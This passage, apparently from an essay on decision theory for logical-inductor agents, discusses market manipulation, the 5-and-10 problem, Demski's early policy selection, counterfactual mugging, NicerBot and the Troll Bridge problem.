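*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that a manipulator loses no money on trades in a market that is later cancelled. In public markets, people may also have outside reasons to accept a loss. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways someone proposing a project could raise the price conditional on its approval without improving the project. Its remedies include human reviewers, so the market would no longer run by itself.

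Traders inside a reasoner have no outside interests, but the list of all efficient programs includes some that trade exactly as a manipulator would. These programs lose money only when their bets settle against them.

### What exploration can't reveal

Exploration shows what happens when an agent acts unexpectedly. As Demski notes in *Predictable Exploration*, this can be misleading if the result depends on what others expect the agent to do.

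Garrabrant gives an example in which an agent takes either 5 or 10 and receives that number plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes 5. If it takes 5 on 99% of days, it earns 5 + 99 = 104 on those days, but 10 + 99 = 109 when it explores 10. The agent concludes that 10 is better and starts taking it more often. Once it takes 10 on 99% of days, it earns 10 + 1 = 11 on those days, and only 5 + 1 = 6 when it explores 5. The agent does better with 10 in every experiment, although it would earn far more by reliably taking 5.

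Exploring predictably would reveal the benefit of being expected to take 5. But if the market can predict the agent's action, its prices for the other actions are again unreliable. Cooperating predictably in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also encourage the opponent to defect.

### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) proposes making the decision in two steps. On day *n*, the agent first uses the prices from a much earlier day *f*(*n*) to choose a policy, which is a program that turns the prices of day *n* into an action. It then applies the policy to the prices of day *n*. The agent explores different policies in a way that the early market can't predict but a later market can.

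In Garrabrant's example, the early market compares the policies "take 5" and "take 10". By day *n*, the market can work out which policy the agent chose, so "take 5" earns about 105 and "take 10" about 10. The early market can learn this from experience, and the agent then takes 5.

Choosing a policy early also helps with commitments. Suppose a reliable predictor computes a digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that already knows the digit is even sees only a $100 loss and refuses. Garrabrant's second obstacle is a problem of this kind. Demski's agent pays as long as the market on day *f*(*n*) can't compute the digit.

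The choice of *f* is the weak point. If *f*(*n*) is half of *n*, the early market's prices already reflect many of the facts that the agent would do better to ignore. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, the agent acts on day 1,000,000 using prices from day 20. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, only 20 traders have started trading by day 20, and the bad ones may not yet have lost much money. The thousandth trader would not influence policy until day 2^1,000.

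Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing *f*. In a comment, Richard Ngo suggests using prices from day *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how to use those from day *f*(*n*). If *f* is the logarithm, the agent on day 1,000,000 would then make that decision using prices from day 4, which reflect even less evidence about which traders to trust.

One policy that could support cooperation between agents is NicerBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. Two NicerBots push each other's probability up until both almost always cooperate. But this isn't a stable equilibrium, because either player would gain by cooperating slightly less. A shrewd opponent might also defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy.

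Early policy selection fails on the Troll Bridge problem. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows it up whenever the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. The bridge is safe if the agent chooses to cross. Suppose a rich pessimist bets that crossing ends badly. On most days, the agent stays away and the market refunds the bet. On exploration days, the bridge blows up and the pessimist wins. Exploration therefore makes the pessimist richer here, although it ruined the pessimist in the 5-and-10 problem.

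Starting with better traders may not help. Demski sketches an argument, which he had not checked in detail, that the agent will eventually prove that crossing is bad. If it had such a proof, it would cross only when exploring, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would be bad. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if crossing is provably bad, then crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this is provable, it is true" about a statement can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and stays away. An early market might not have found the proof yet, but it eventually will because *f*(*n*) keeps growing.

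In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests treating beliefs about untaken actions as subjective, constrained only by some basic consistency rules. An agent could then prove that crossing the bridge leads to a bad result and still expect a good result if it crossed, so the proof would no longer stop it from crossing. But if consistency is the only requirement, an agent may also be allowed to wrongly expect nothing from taking 10, and it would still never find out that it was wrong.
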